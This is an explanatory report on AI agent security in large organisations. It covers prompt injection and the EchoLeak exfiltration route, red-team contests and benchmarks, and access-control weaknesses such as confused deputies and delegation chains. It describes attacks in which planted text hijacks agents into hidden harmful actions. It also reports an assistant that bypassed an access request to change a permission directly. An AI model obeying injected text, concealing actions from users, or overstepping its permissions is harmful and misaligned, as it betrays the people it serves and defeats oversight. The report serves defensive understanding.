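# Security standards and AI agents: new attack surfaces in large organisations and the gaps in the rules

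## What is a tool-using AI agent, and what is a security standard?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions over several steps. The model is nearly always a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and generates a continuation of it. An LLM can only produce text on its own, but it becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are functions it can call to query a database, send an email, make a payment or run a command. Each tool returns its result to the model. Companies now use agents to write software and handle routine paperwork, sometimes with very little human attention.

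Most organisations use the term "security standard" loosely, to mean a document that sets out how to protect systems and data. The standards now in force were mostly written with one of three things in mind: an employee who logs in, a program that does the same thing every time, or, in the newer AI standards, a model that produces an output for someone to read. Because of how it works, an agent fits none of these descriptions well.

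### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department types a request: check invoice 4471 against the supplier's contract, and approve it if the two agree.

1. The program that runs the agent assembles a single text. It contains the company's standing instructions (never approve more than €20,000, for instance), a description of each available tool, and the clerk's goal. This text goes into the context window, the limited span of text that a model can process at one time.
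2. The model processes the text and generates a request for a tool, in a fixed format: fetch invoice 4471. The model itself touches nothing. The surrounding program parses the request and makes the call, using whatever credentials the company has given the agent.
3. The invoice comes back as text. The supplier is billing 120 hours of maintenance in June at €95 an hour. The program adds this to the context window.
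4. The model runs again on the longer text and generates a request for the contract, which gives a rate of €90 and mentions an amendment. Nobody had planned for an amendment. The model generates a third request, to search for it, and the result shows that the rate rose to €95 on 1 July.
5. The June invoice is therefore €600 too high. The model might now request a hold on the payment, or an email to the supplier. Once it generates an ordinary answer instead of a tool request, the loop ends. The program can also break off the loop at a limit on steps or cost, or pause it until a person approves.

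Developers write the program that runs this loop without specifying which steps the agent will take. In this case, the agent ran a search that neither the clerk nor the developer had asked for.

### The parts, and how they connect

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes an agentic system as an LLM together with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Memory is whatever the system stores outside the context window and loads again later, such as a note that a particular supplier tends to bill at next quarter's rates. The agencies also include permissions among an agent's attributes. In practice, these are credentials, the accounts and keys that give the agent access to the ledger or the archive. Some agents can start sub-agents, which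 each take on part of the job. The invoice agent might start one to read a 200-page contract and report only the clauses on price.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps state over several turns, plans and executes sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. Chu contrasts this with a stateless LLM, which takes one input and emits one output, so that a filter at each end covers it. This overstates the protection filters give, since determined users often get past them, but the structural difference is real. An agent has many inputs and outputs, and a series of individually permitted actions can together cause harm.

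Tools used to need custom code to connect each application to each data source. In late 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that replaces much of that code with a common message format. A draft of the MCP specification distinguishes hosts (the applications that run the model), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers (which provide data, prompt templates and tools to the model). The clerk's accounting assistant would be a host, with one server for the document archive and another for the ledger. A different company may have written each of them.

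MCP is spreading fast, judging by download figures from Anthropic, its creator. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which announced the protocol's fifth version, put monthly downloads of MCP development kits above 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor proxy for users, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The new version tightens how the protocol handles authorisation.

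### What separates an agent from a chatbot and a script

Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that "agent" has many possible definitions and that most people who use the word assume everyone shares theirs. He makes an exception for Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, whose December 2024 post for Anthropic usefully distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, LLMs and tools follow code paths that a developer set in advance, while in an agent the LLM directs its own process and tool use.

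A conventional automation script is even less like an agent. *Building Effective AI Agents*, Anthropic's paper for business customers, says that someone maps every step of such a script in advance. A script for the invoice task would compare the billed rate with the contract rate and report a mismatch, but it would look for the amendment only if its developer had programmed it to. The script is therefore less useful than the agent but much easier to test, because a tester can run every branch. A well-written script also keeps its instructions separate from its data, so it treats whatever the supplier types into the invoice's comments field only as data. When programmers let the two mix, attackers can send commands to a database through a web form, but security engineers have known for decades how to fix that bug.

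An LLM has no such separation. The company's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice all reach it as text in one context window. If the clerk pastes the invoice into a chatbot, a sentence in the invoice can influence the reply, but the clerk decides what to do with that reply. An agent also receives instructions and data together, but it can act, and nobody has fixed its steps in advance. An outsider who can put text in front of an agent may therefore be able to steer what it does. This attack is called prompt injection.

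There is no sharp line between agents, workflows and chatbots. A workflow that uses an LLM at one step follows a fixed sequence, but outside text can still reach the model, and a chatbot with web search already calls a tool. For a security review, the product label matters less than which tools the model can call without anyone's approval and who can write the text that reaches it.

### How many large organisations run agents

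The most recent large survey is *The state of AI in 2026*, from the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

The survey asked how much respondents' organisations were using AI agents in each of several business functions. It defined agents as AI systems "based on foundation models that act in the real world" and able to plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as an LLM.) This is close to the definition used here, but respondents had to judge for themselves what qualified, and some will have counted fixed workflows that include an LLM.

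The 40% covers only respondents who said their organisation was scaling agents. It leaves out those who answered that they were experimenting with agents or piloting them, so the share of large organisations with some agent running somewhere is higher. Scaling agents in one function also doesn't mean using them throughout the organisation. Respondents most often reported scaling in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, and no more than 12% of the whole sample reported it in any single function.

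The online survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 people in 97 countries, 595 of them at large organisations. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. The respondents were not a random sample. In a simple random sample of 595, chance alone would move a 40% share by about four points either way, so a rise of 13 points would be unlikely to be noise. The figures also count people, not companies, and nobody checked the answers against actual systems. A marketing manager, for example, may have little idea what the software team runs. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. The sample is small for critical sectors, those whose failure would endanger the public or the economy, with only 52 respondents from health care providers and payers and 44 from insurers in the breakdown by industry. The survey is decent evidence that agents have moved past the trial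 stage in a large minority of big companies, but it can't support a precise figure for hospitals.

### The vocabulary of access control

Each of those deployments has to fit into an organisation's existing access control, the machinery that determines who may do what on its systems.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. A person might prove their identity with a password and a phone, and a program might use a secret key. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do, for example read invoices but not release payments. People often confuse the two. The difference matters a lot with agents, because an agent can authenticate successfully and still request something that no one wanted.

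A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. An access token is a string of characters that a service issues after authentication and the program attaches to later requests. Tokens can expire and can be limited, for example to read-only access. Many work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one has the same access as the agent until the token expires or someone revokes it.

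Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as needed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who is asking. A developer can work out the right permissions for a script from its code. This is harder for the invoice agent, because nobody knew beforehand that it would need the folder of amendments. An administrator who grants too little access will see the agent stall and the clerks complain, while the danger of granting too much stays hidden until something goes wrong.

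An audit log records which account did what, and when. Investigators use it to reconstruct incidents, and auditors use it to check that people followed the rules. The log identifies users by their accounts, so if the agent works through the clerk's own account, the log shows the clerk's name beside a search that the clerk never asked for.

### What people call a standard

The same group of agencies warns that "the immaturity of relevant standards" worsens the risks of agents. The word "standard" covers several kinds of document, which differ most in who can enforce them. In the table below, ISO and IEC are international standards organisations, NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and OWASP is a non-profit foundation for software security.

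| Kind of document | What it contains | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Duties, with penalties for breach | The EU's AI Act | Regulators and courts, through orders and fines |
| Supervisory guidance | What a regulator expects of the firms it oversees | A banking supervisor's letter on the use of models | The supervisor, through inspections, where a law stands behind the expectation |
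| Certifiable management standard | Requirements for how an organisation manages its security or its AI | ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, ISO/IEC 42001 for AI | A certification body, which can refuse or withdraw a certificate, and customers who insist on one |
| Control catalogue | Security controls: specific safeguards that an organisation can implement and an assessor can check | NIST's SP 800-53 | Nobody, until a law, a contract or an organisation's own policy adopts it |
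| Threat list | Known kinds of attack or weakness | OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications | Nobody |

Security documents gain force when laws, contracts or courts rely on them. US federal agencies have to apply NIST's catalogue to their own systems, while a private retailer can ignore it unless a customer writes it into a contract. The force of a control overlay, which selects and adapts controls from a catalogue for one kind of system, also depends on who requires it. Under EU product law, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. A court deciding whether a company was careless may look at what well-known voluntary standards recommended at the time.

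A company can hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and still run an agent with far too much access, if it overlooked the agent in its own risk assessment. The auditor checks that the company has a working process for finding risks and for choosing and running controls, but doesn't attack the invoice agent to see whether it pays out.

Technical protocols are standards in another sense. Anthropic describes MCP as the industry standard for connecting agents to applications, which is a claim about compatibility. A server and a host that conform to the protocol can exchange messages, but conformance is no evidence that the company behind the server is honest or competent.

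Since 29 September 2026, an executive order has required US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for whatever US law defines as artificial intelligence. The Hindustan Times printed the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The scope of existing rules stays the same for now, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives set by people. This includes agents, but also chatbots and spam filters, so a rule that borrows the definition still has to deal with tools and permissions separately.

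## How can text that an agent reads take control of it?

The supplier in the invoice example can write anything in the invoice's comments field. If it writes an instruction there, such as to skip the search for amendments or use a new bank account, the model may follow it in its next tool request. The supplier can do this without a password or access to the company's network.

### No boundary inside the model

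An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens in the context window to compute how likely each possible next token is. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces tool requests in the same way as any other text. The computation never separates tokens that are instructions from tokens that are material to work on.

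Developers insert markers that show which text came from the company, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give these sources different weight. They call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, describes an example of such training. In one exercise, a constraint such as a length limit appeared in the developer's message in 70% of tasks and in the user's message in the rest. An answer earned a reward only if it met the constraint and dealt with the request. Training can make it less likely that a stray instruction in an invoice shapes the next tool request, but it can't rule this out, because the markers are tokens too and the weight the model gives them is a learned tendency.

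The web-form attack on databases is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. Programs can prevent it by enforcing the boundary between commands and data. Suppose a website looks up invoices by supplier name and builds each query by pasting the visitor's text into the middle of a command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early and add a command of their own, which the database then executes. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank for the name, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text fills the blank, so it treats anything the visitor types as a name to look up.

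In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating the two attacks alike. He had noticed that many security professionals with a background in web applications do this and so expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. An LLM only predicts the next token, so a program has no separate channel for outside text. Developers can mark that text, train the model to rank instructions, or scan for attacks, but these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use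 for an LLM.

The argument applies to current LLMs, and a future design might process instructions and data separately. But the history of SQL injection suggests that protection could be slow to arrive. The attack is nearly 30 years old, and by David C's account it peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

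Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, goes too far in equating any untrusted text that an agent retrieves with executable code. A vulnerable database runs an injected command every time, whereas most injected instructions have no effect on a well-trained model. But this unpredictability makes testing harder. An engineer who has repaired an SQL flaw can replay the attack and confirm that it fails. The program running an LLM usually picks each token partly at random, so a text that failed nine times may work on the tenth.

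### Who the attacker is

*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who might persuade a customer-service agent to disclose internal data. In indirect injection, the attacker supplies material that the agent will read while working for someone else. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, where a user tries to get a model to ignore its safety limits, and researchers draw the line between the two in different places.

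For a company whose agents serve its own staff, the indirect form is usually the bigger worry, because the attacker can be anyone who can send an email or publish a web page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. Attackers can also put instructions in parts of a web page that people never see, and Chhabra and colleagues describe attacks through images and audio. Tool descriptions and an agent's stored memory can carry malicious instructions too.

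### From an inbox to an outside server

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can answer questions using an employee's email and files. In mid-2025 it turned out to have a flaw called EchoLeak. According to Chhabra and colleagues, emails containing specially written text could make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, alongside ordinary programming errors.

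Attacks of this type involve no break-in. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like routine business but contains instructions for the assistant. The mail system delivers it, and the assistant can then find it like anything else in the mailbox. Later, the employee asks the assistant a question to which the email seems relevant. The assistant's search step loads the email into the context window together with internal documents on the subject. The outsider's instructions then lead the model to write an answer that puts confidential details from those documents somewhere that makes software contact an outside server, such as the web address of an image. When the employee's program tries to load the image, the request carries the details to the attacker.

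Microsoft runs Copilot as a cloud service and fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A fix like this closes one attack route, but the model still receives emails and internal documents as one text.

Access control doesn't stop such a leak, because the assistant opens only files that the employee is allowed to open. The attack requires outside text in the context window, access to private data and a way to send information out. The invoice agent meets all three conditions if it can read suppliers' comments, search the contract archive and send email.

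### The early tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran an early experiment on indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions, which it calls "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests in AgentDojo, an open-source environment from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious one that the attacker has planted in the data. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

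The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random part of the workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, where the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other simulated settings, although the red teamers had not designed them for those settings.

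That model is two years old, so a buyer can't use its 81% to judge the agents on sale today. The jump from 11% is still relevant because both measurements used the same model. A low score against known attacks may only mean that the developer also knew about those attacks.

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The UK institute and several AI developers sponsored it. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools and explicit rules, and offered prizes worth $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every target behaviour at least once.

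Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, against 5.7% for direct ones. For forbidden actions, as opposed to leaks or forbidden content, the gap was wider still, at 36.8% against 4.2%. One plausible reason is that developers had spent years training models to refuse bad requests from users and much less time on bad instructions in tool results. (The percentages count successes per user session, which is presumably why they exceed the 3.4% that the raw totals give.)

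The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most came close to 100% when given ten. The attacks were hand-picked and had already worked at least once, so the result describes what a well-prepared attacker can do, not the average risk from a stranger's email.

### The 2026 results

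Gray Swan's next contest on the subject dealt only with indirect injection and set attackers a harder task. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and text in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks complete, so the user misses the deadline.

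The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them, or 3.2%, succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 8.5%. Agents that called tools through text were more vulnerable (4.8%) than those that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). The rates are far below those of 2025, but the models, scenarios, definition of success and counting method all changed, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of progress.

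Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in 44% to 81% of cases. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For large organisations, the fact that attacks carry over between models may matter more than average success rates, because many of these organisations rely on the same few models and an attacker who finds one text that works can use it on many companies.

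CAISI, which contributed to the analysis, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that models differ sharply in robustness. More capable models are not consistently more robust, so a company can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to hijack.

By autumn 2026, the best models resisted nearly all of the contest's attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's October safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, which found that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of these attacks when testers replay them. The paper nevertheless finds that prompt injection remains a problem.

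The team, which itself works at Google DeepMind, wrote 100 synthetic scenarios in which the attacker's goal is harmless and unrelated to the user's request. For example, a user asks for a tutoring session, and the planted text is meant to make the agent record blood pressure and heart rate readings. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent calls exactly the right tool with almost exactly the right values. A group of cooperating AI agents carries out the attacks, revising the text after seeing the result of each attempt, for up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each model withstood when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

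| Model under attack | Scenarios withstood after 150 attempts | Scenarios withstood after up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The last three are among the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gemini 4 Argon withstood all 100 scenarios through 150 attempts when the attackers were weaker Gemini models. A model with a perfect score can therefore still fail against a better attacker, and the next generation of models will include better attackers.

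The results in the table may not carry over to real attacks. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally puts around its models. A harmless goal is also probably easier to achieve than a theft, because it gives the model no sign that anything is wrong. The team prepared the attacker's strategies on an older Gemini model, which may have put the Gemini models at a disadvantage, and they tested no OpenAI or Anthropic models. In a smaller test with Google's outer defences running, a version of the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini model in the table, in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts.

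Two other tests from the autumn support this conclusion. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests models that generate compliance paperwork from source documents in which someone has planted instructions. The attacks succeeded in 10.7% of cases on Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% on the much older GPT-4o, and 84% to 90% on three small open-weight models. Plain orders to override the task never worked on Claude Sonnet 5 and attempts to extract data worked in 2% of cases, so other kinds of attack must account for most of its average. The three small models are now old, but Kurakin and colleagues also found little resistance in new and much larger open-weight models. A hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model in-house to keep its data private may be giving up substantial protection against injection.

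*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a compromise when an LLM judged them, and 15.4% when a simpler automatic check did. The four-point gap between two ways of scoring the same runs shows that these rates are imprecise. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs, so operators can't count on an agent to warn them of an attack.

### A hundred attempts at one per cent

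An attack that succeeds in only 1% of attempts can still be likely to succeed at least once, because the attacker chooses how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 100, that is about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
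|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the contest) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Emails cost almost nothing to send, and a big company's agents may process thousands of outside documents a day. A single successful attack can be enough to empty a file store. A defence that lets through one attack in a hundred is therefore inadequate, as a login page that accepted one wrong password in a hundred would be.

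Real attempts, however, depart from independence in both directions. CAISI took five malicious tasks with an average success rate of 57% and tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had been independent, with a 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and practically every task would have succeeded at least once. The average rose only to 80%. The 57% was an average over easy and hard tasks, and on some of the hard ones the attack mostly kept failing. An attack that always succeeded on four tasks and never on the fifth would also average 80%.

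The same clustering shows up in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of some 324 for each of its 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 7 scenarios should have survived, but 24 did. The uneven spread explains part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others. The formula exaggerates the danger for a company whose agent resembles one of the hard scenarios.

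Assuming a steady pace of successful attacks understates the danger when the attacker learns. In the DeepMind experiment, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon had succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios after 150 attempts. At a steady pace, they would have succeeded in about 26 after 320 attempts. The actual number was 34. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if the attacker revises its text after every failure.

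David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the logs may help defenders detect them early. A company that notices and blocks the sender after ten of a hundred attempts avoids the other ninety. This only helps if the attacker practises on the company's own system, and an attacker who can rent the same model will practise elsewhere. Attempts on different companies also aren't independent, because a text that works on a widely used model may work against many of the companies using it in the same week.

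### How far the numbers reach

These figures don't measure how often attackers succeed against companies. Contestants in the Gray Swan event could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A real attacker usually has to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and advise against using them to measure the security of real deployments.

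In other respects the tests understate the risk. The contestants had one turn, while a real attacker can plant something and wait for months. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that covers attacks building up across several sessions. One person did all the classification. The search ended in April 2026, so a newer benchmark may have filled the gap. The tests also give an agent a handful of simulated tools and a short task. A live agent may have hundreds of tools, unusual local permissions and outside text arriving from several sources at once.

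Developers choose which of their own tests to run and which results to publish. In the DeepMind paper, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 100, 87 or 66 scenarios, depending on the attacker and the number of attempts, and a developer could truthfully publish any one of these figures alone. Developers can also choose whether to keep their outer defences on during a test and whether to let the model reason before it acts. The DeepMind team deserves some credit for publishing unflattering numbers about its own product.

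Test scores can also mislead when a model has been trained on similar attacks. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave developers the attacks that participants had used on their models, so later low scores on the same attacks may partly reflect training on them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists Gray Swan among the sources of the prompt injection scenarios that Reflection used in training. That is a sensible way to train a model, but it makes Gray Swan's tests less informative about how the model would handle a new kind of attack.

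A success rate also doesn't show how much harm each successful attack would do. The five tasks that CAISI repeated ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Even a low success rate on the ransom task would deserve more attention than a high one on the email task. David C suggests planning for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to an agent's tools.

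## Whose authority does an agent act under?

The damage an attacker can do through a hijacked agent depends on what the agent can access. Companies usually run the agent under the account of the person it works for, a service account shared with other programs, or an identity of its own. The choice also determines how much an investigator can learn from the audit log afterwards.

### Borrowed, shared and separate accounts

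The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's credentials. A clerk signs in, and an agent that checks invoices works through her session with the same access she has. If she can also read staff expenses and issue refunds, so can the agent, though checking invoices requires neither. After a bad payment, the company can't tell from the log whether she or the agent made it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, reports that handing personal credentials to agents has quickly become common. It identifies financial transactions and the sharing of health records as the most worrying cases, where organisations need proof of who did what.

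With a shared service account, the agent doesn't need the clerk's password, but the account must have enough access for the most demanding program that uses it, so the other programs get more access than they need. The log then doesn't show which agent acted or who asked it to. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. On a shared administrator account, such a change could go through and would look like an administrator's routine decision.

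An agent with its own identity can have permissions that fit its job, and an administrator can switch it off without locking out a person. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends a separate identity for every agent. When an agent works for one person, he recommends that each request also carry that person's identity and that the agent be able to do only what both are allowed to do. For example, if a clerk may open invoices, contracts and payroll, and the agent may open invoices, contracts and the suppliers' mailbox, the agent can open only invoices and contracts when working for the clerk. The log shows both names.

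Separate identities for agents need upkeep. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, points out that agents can exist for seconds and that anyone can copy them at scale. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the resulting risks include identities that outlive their agents and dormant credentials that an attacker can use. Thakker's rule also has nothing to combine when an agent doesn't work for a particular person. His example, an agent that sorts support tickets across all customers, runs under its own identity alone, so what it can access depends entirely on how narrowly someone has set its permissions.

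### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give an example that fits this definition. A company gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch to all devices and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it". The agent does both. The insider is outside the privileged IT group and couldn't have deleted the logs himself, but the system checks only the agent's permissions.

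Thakker's combined permissions would stop the insider, because the deletion would need the insider's rights as well as the agent's. They do much less against indirect prompt injection. If a supplier hides instructions in an invoice and a finance director asks the invoice agent to check it, the request carries the director's identity. The supplier can then get the agent to do anything that both the director and the agent are allowed to do. The log will name the director and the agent, but not the supplier.

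Some companies don't give agents credentials. The agent sends its request through a proxy, a separate program that adds the credential before forwarding the request. The agent never sees the credential, so it can't leak it. But Thakker warns that a proxy which does this for any request is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". The proxy needs to verify which agent is calling and send credentials only to approved destinations.

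### A procurement agent, step by step

The agencies' guide also describes a fictional company that deploys an agent to approve purchases and deal with vendors. The guide doesn't match each stage of the story to a failed control, but the following controls fit.

| What happens | Control that should help | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts | Least privilege | The company sets permissions for convenience, not for the task |
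| It evaluates those permissions only at launch | Periodic access review | Nobody looks again |
| Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs | Independent checking | They treat its approval as if someone had verified it |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow | Supplier risk assessment | The rating reflects what the tool does, not the access of the agent it feeds |
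| The attacker uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments | Authentication and authorisation | The identity is genuine and has the necessary permissions |
| No alert goes off | Anomaly detection | Approving payments is the agent's normal work |
| Investigators look at the records | Audit log | The entries show a trusted agent doing its job |

Least privilege is the most important control, because if it fails, several others can work as designed and still not help. The log, for example, correctly shows that the agent approved the payments. Thakker's rule for agents that change computer infrastructure would also suit purchasing. He treats proposing a change and applying it as separate permissions, and an agent's changes go through the same review as a person's. If the procurement agent had only been able to propose payments, the attacker could not have used it to approve them.

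The guide's scenario treats two kinds of attack as one, though they need different remedies. It describes an attacker who can "inherit" the agent's privileges, which suggests a stolen key, and then exploit them through carefully worded requests, which is a confused deputy attack. A key that expires quickly is less useful to a thief, but it doesn't stop an attacker who only feeds the agent misleading text, because the agent makes every request with its own valid key.

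Having its own identity doesn't stop this agent from making the payments. They go out under an identity that is trusted, so the logs look legitimate and detection takes longer. A distinct identity lets an organisation restrict an agent and recognise it in a log, but the organisation still has to set the restrictions.

Who writes the log also matters. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends relying on records made by the systems that receive an agent's requests and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. Those records would give the procurement investigators reliable times and amounts, but wouldn't lead them to the compromised tool unless the requests carried some trace of it.

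### Permissions that go stale

Checking permission before every action takes time, so many systems check once, when a program starts, and store the result. This is tolerable for a script that does the same tasks each night, but an agent may make dozens of calls that nobody predicted while circumstances change. Suppose an agent starts at 8:00 on behalf of an employee who is authorised to release payments, and at 10:00 she moves to another department and loses that authority. If the system still relies on the result from 8:00 at 15:00, the agent can release a payment that she no longer could.

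The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe how an attacker could use such a gap. In their example, a support agent retrieves account information for customers. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component gets the agent to call sensitive account-management functions. Those functions should require a check for each request, but the agent keeps using the stored "allow" decision. Because the company has also separated its systems poorly, the attacker can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

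Short-lived tokens limit the problem. If a token lasts 15 minutes and the server checks permissions again before renewing it, the agent can use a withdrawn permission for at most 15 minutes. Thakker warns that keeping a refresh token beside the agent amounts to giving it a long-lived secret, because a program can exchange a refresh token for new access tokens.

Kantara uses the term "identity drift" for a slower form of the same problem, in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same. For example, a manager may approve an agent to summarise tickets without considering whether its access would still be safe if someone later connected it to a refund tool.

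The agencies recommend deciding centrally whether to allow each action while the agent runs. This solves only the problem of outdated permissions. A fresh check establishes that the agent may release a payment right now, but the result is the same whether the request came from the clerk or from a sentence in an invoice.

### Delegation chains

When one agent hands work to another, the limits on the original requester can stop applying even without an attack. Say the clerk may read contracts only for her own region. Her invoice agent passes the job to a contract agent that serves the whole company. The contract agent queries the archive with its own credential, which gives access to every contract, so the archive returns whatever the agent requests.

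*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from the access-control vendor Permit.io, says that existing methods can handle a single step of delegation if developers implement them carefully. Problems arise when agent A calls agent B, which calls service C, because C often sees B's credential but little about the user's intent or limits. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, drawing on another vendor, WorkOS, also treats delegation over several steps as the unresolved hard problem. Both vendors sell products in this area, so they benefit if the problem looks hard. But the OpenID Foundation (2026), which looks after one of the main identity standards, made a related admission to NIST in March when it wrote that agents expect detailed answers from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

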